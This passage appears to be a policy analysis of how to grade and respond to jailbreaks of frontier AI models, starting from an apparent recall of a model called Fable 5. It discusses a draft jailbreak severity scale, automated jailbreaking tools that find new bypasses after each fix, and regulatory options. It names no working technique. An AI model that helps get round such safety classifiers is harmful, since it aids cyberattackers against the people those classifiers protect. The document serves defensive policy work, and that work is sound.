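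Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but this weakened the model for defence roughly as much as she expected, because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws. The line between the categories is also hard to apply, because whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk depends on whether other widely available models could find it, and a classifier can't determine from a request which flaws the code contains.

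These side effects would accumulate if jailbreaks became routine. If each fix wrongly blocked another 0.1% of coding requests, and the errors didn't overlap, 50 fixes would wrongly block another 5%. Developers can retrain classifiers to remove some of these errors, as Anthropic says it intends to do, but an automated attacker could produce new jailbreaks faster than developers can refine the old fixes. A developer that fixes every minor jailbreak could make its model steadily less useful while barely affecting attackers.

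### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first requires a measure of their severity. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

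Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target, task or attack it works on | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | A technique that needs little skill with AI models |
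| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. Because the levels are roughly exponential, adding scores is a bit like multiplying the underlying risks. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix it quickly.

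If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in software used all over the internet. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Getting the same output from a model today provides no capability gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

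A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new on today's model could score much higher if it still works on a more capable successor. Each score is therefore valid only for a particular model at a particular time, and developers would need to reassess old jailbreaks with every release.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 because weaker models could produce the same output. That would hold even though the jailbreak was easy to use and anyone could find it after the press described it. The zero rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere does no extra harm. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which wrote it just after a recall that would have been harder to justify under the rule.

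The scale alone wouldn't have ended the June dispute. Officials could have accepted every definition and still insisted that the capability gain was high, because they were worried about what the technique might do next. But with the scale, both sides would at least have known which experiment to run.

### Scoring a packaged automated attacker

Suppose specialists spend months developing software that jailbreaks Fable 5 and then keep it private. The software would score zero for discoverability, and if it also took an expert to operate, it would score low for ease of weaponisation. The UK AI Security Institute's software from February 2026 roughly fit this description, although it targeted other safeguards.

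If someone put the software in a simple package and sold it openly, the jailbroken model would give the same answers as before, so the capability gain would not change. But the other two scores would rise to near their maximum, raising the total, and the same jailbreak could move up a level or more. Breadth might also rise if the package could search for a new jailbreak whenever a buyer wanted a different kind of help.

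A widely available automated jailbreaking tool should also change how assessors score unpublished jailbreaks. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, but it is close to public if cheap software can find it overnight. Assessors would need a copy of the best available tool to check what it can find.

The draft handles automation less well because it grades a single technique and lets a developer close the case once it blocks that technique. An automated attacker will keep producing new techniques after each fix, so the software itself needs grading. Anthropic's provision for raising the level when there is no quick fix could cover this, but only if the assessors choose to apply it.

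Capability gain, as the draft defines it, also gives most weight to help for experts. Suppose a package lets 10,000 novices carry out attacks that any competent hacker could already manage. The capability score may be low because experts gain nothing, yet the total harm could be large. The score for ease of weaponisation partly offsets this, unless an assessor decides that the capability gain is zero and ends the assessment there. Assessors should therefore compare what a novice can do with and without the jailbreak, as well as considering what the most capable public tool can do.

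### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum's proposal of November 2026 has more companies behind it than Anthropic's own draft. Anthropic had named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners in that draft. The Forum's members in June also included Meta and OpenAI, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026).

According to Ferreira, the Forum's version grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic's draft had a fourth axis, discoverability, which this description omits. The Forum may have made it part of ease of deployment. If the Forum dropped discoverability, a secret jailbreak and a public one could get the same score, and the scale would only partly reflect the change when someone packages an automated attacker for sale.

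The Forum is following the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in two decades of such scoring. A software flaw's technical severity usually changes little after discovery, but a jailbreak's capability gain can fall to zero when a better open model comes out.

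The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about jailbreaks and other threats. A shared scale could help recipients identify which warnings are urgent. But xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not on Meserole's list, and all three have released models that testers found easy to jailbreak.

### Policies for routine jailbreaks

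Recalling a model for every jailbreak would be unworkable. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days. If every report led to a recall that long, and the next report came an average of one month after the model returned, the model would be available 61% of the time. If the next report came after an average of one week, the model would be available 27% of the time. Automated attackers could easily produce reports at that rate.

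Such a policy would also give a lot of power to whoever files the reports. If a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, a competitor or a hostile state could take a company's best model off the market by finding one with an automated search. Developers would have less reason to invite outside testers, since every finding could cost them weeks of revenue.

Ignoring reports would be unsafe, so somebody has to find the serious ones. If one reported jailbreak in 200 is serious, there is a 39% chance of at least one serious jailbreak in a year with 100 reports, and a more than 99% chance in a year with 1,000.

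The industry's preferred response to jailbreaks is to triage them by severity, which Anthropic, its partners and the Frontier Model Forum all support in some form. Anthropic has promised to start work on emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and has set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. If an expert needs four hours to grade a report, 1,000 reports a year would occupy about two people, but automated tools could send 100,000, which would occupy about 200. Developers would then need software to reproduce reports and group duplicates.

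Triage works badly if developers rate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outside researchers any concrete way to report jailbreaks. It would help to have an independent assessor score each jailbreak's severity, and to give developers deadlines for acting that depend on the score.

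Requiring minimum safeguards would shift attention from individual jailbreaks to the whole system of defences. FAR.AI supports this approach with its Minimal Standard, and Fable 5 resisted all the attacks in FAR.AI's July test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, goes further by having government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

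Under a minimum standard, one narrow jailbreak wouldn't be grounds for a recall if the developer had the required defences and fixed serious problems on time. The standard would also cover companies that make no voluntary commitments, which matters because attackers can choose the weakest service. Its main drawback is that it can go out of date. Defences that stopped July's attacks may not stop an automated attacker the following spring, so the agency in charge would have to keep testing them against new tools.

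Pre-release testing has the broadest support. President Trump's executive order of June 2 asked agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic has promised expanded early access to its models and their safeguards. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that federal agencies also had until August 1 to create a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. Classifying the process keeps dangerous details secret but makes it hard for outsiders to check the government's conclusions.

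Testing before release can find weak safeguards, but the Fable 5 case shows the limits of such testing. Anthropic says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found their technique within days. Automated attackers would let testers try far more attacks in the same 30 days, which may be the clearest way automation helps defenders, though no test can cover jailbreaks that depend on tools nobody has built yet.

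Approval before release is the most contested option. An administration official told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Two weeks after the recall, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety.

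Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear and transparent procedures. Some members of Congress made a similar complaint. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more security. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to restrict their models if they didn't follow the voluntary path (S&P Global).

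Approval would give the government its greatest influence before a model spreads, but it couldn't settle how to respond to a jailbreak found three days later. A licensing law would also need a test for how severe a jailbreak is, and responses less drastic than a recall. Regulators could require a fix by a deadline, restrict only the affected capability, or limit that capability to vetted users while the developer works on a classifier. In June, an order restricting Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for a few days would have addressed much of the government's stated concern while letting people keep using the model for everything else.

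A combination of a required minimum standard for all highly capable hosted models, testing before release, and triage after release by someone other than the developer would probably work best. Recall would remain available when the developer can't quickly block a jailbreak that is broad, easy to obtain and gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Based on the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak didn't meet all of these conditions, but a packaged automated attacker that kept working after each fix could.
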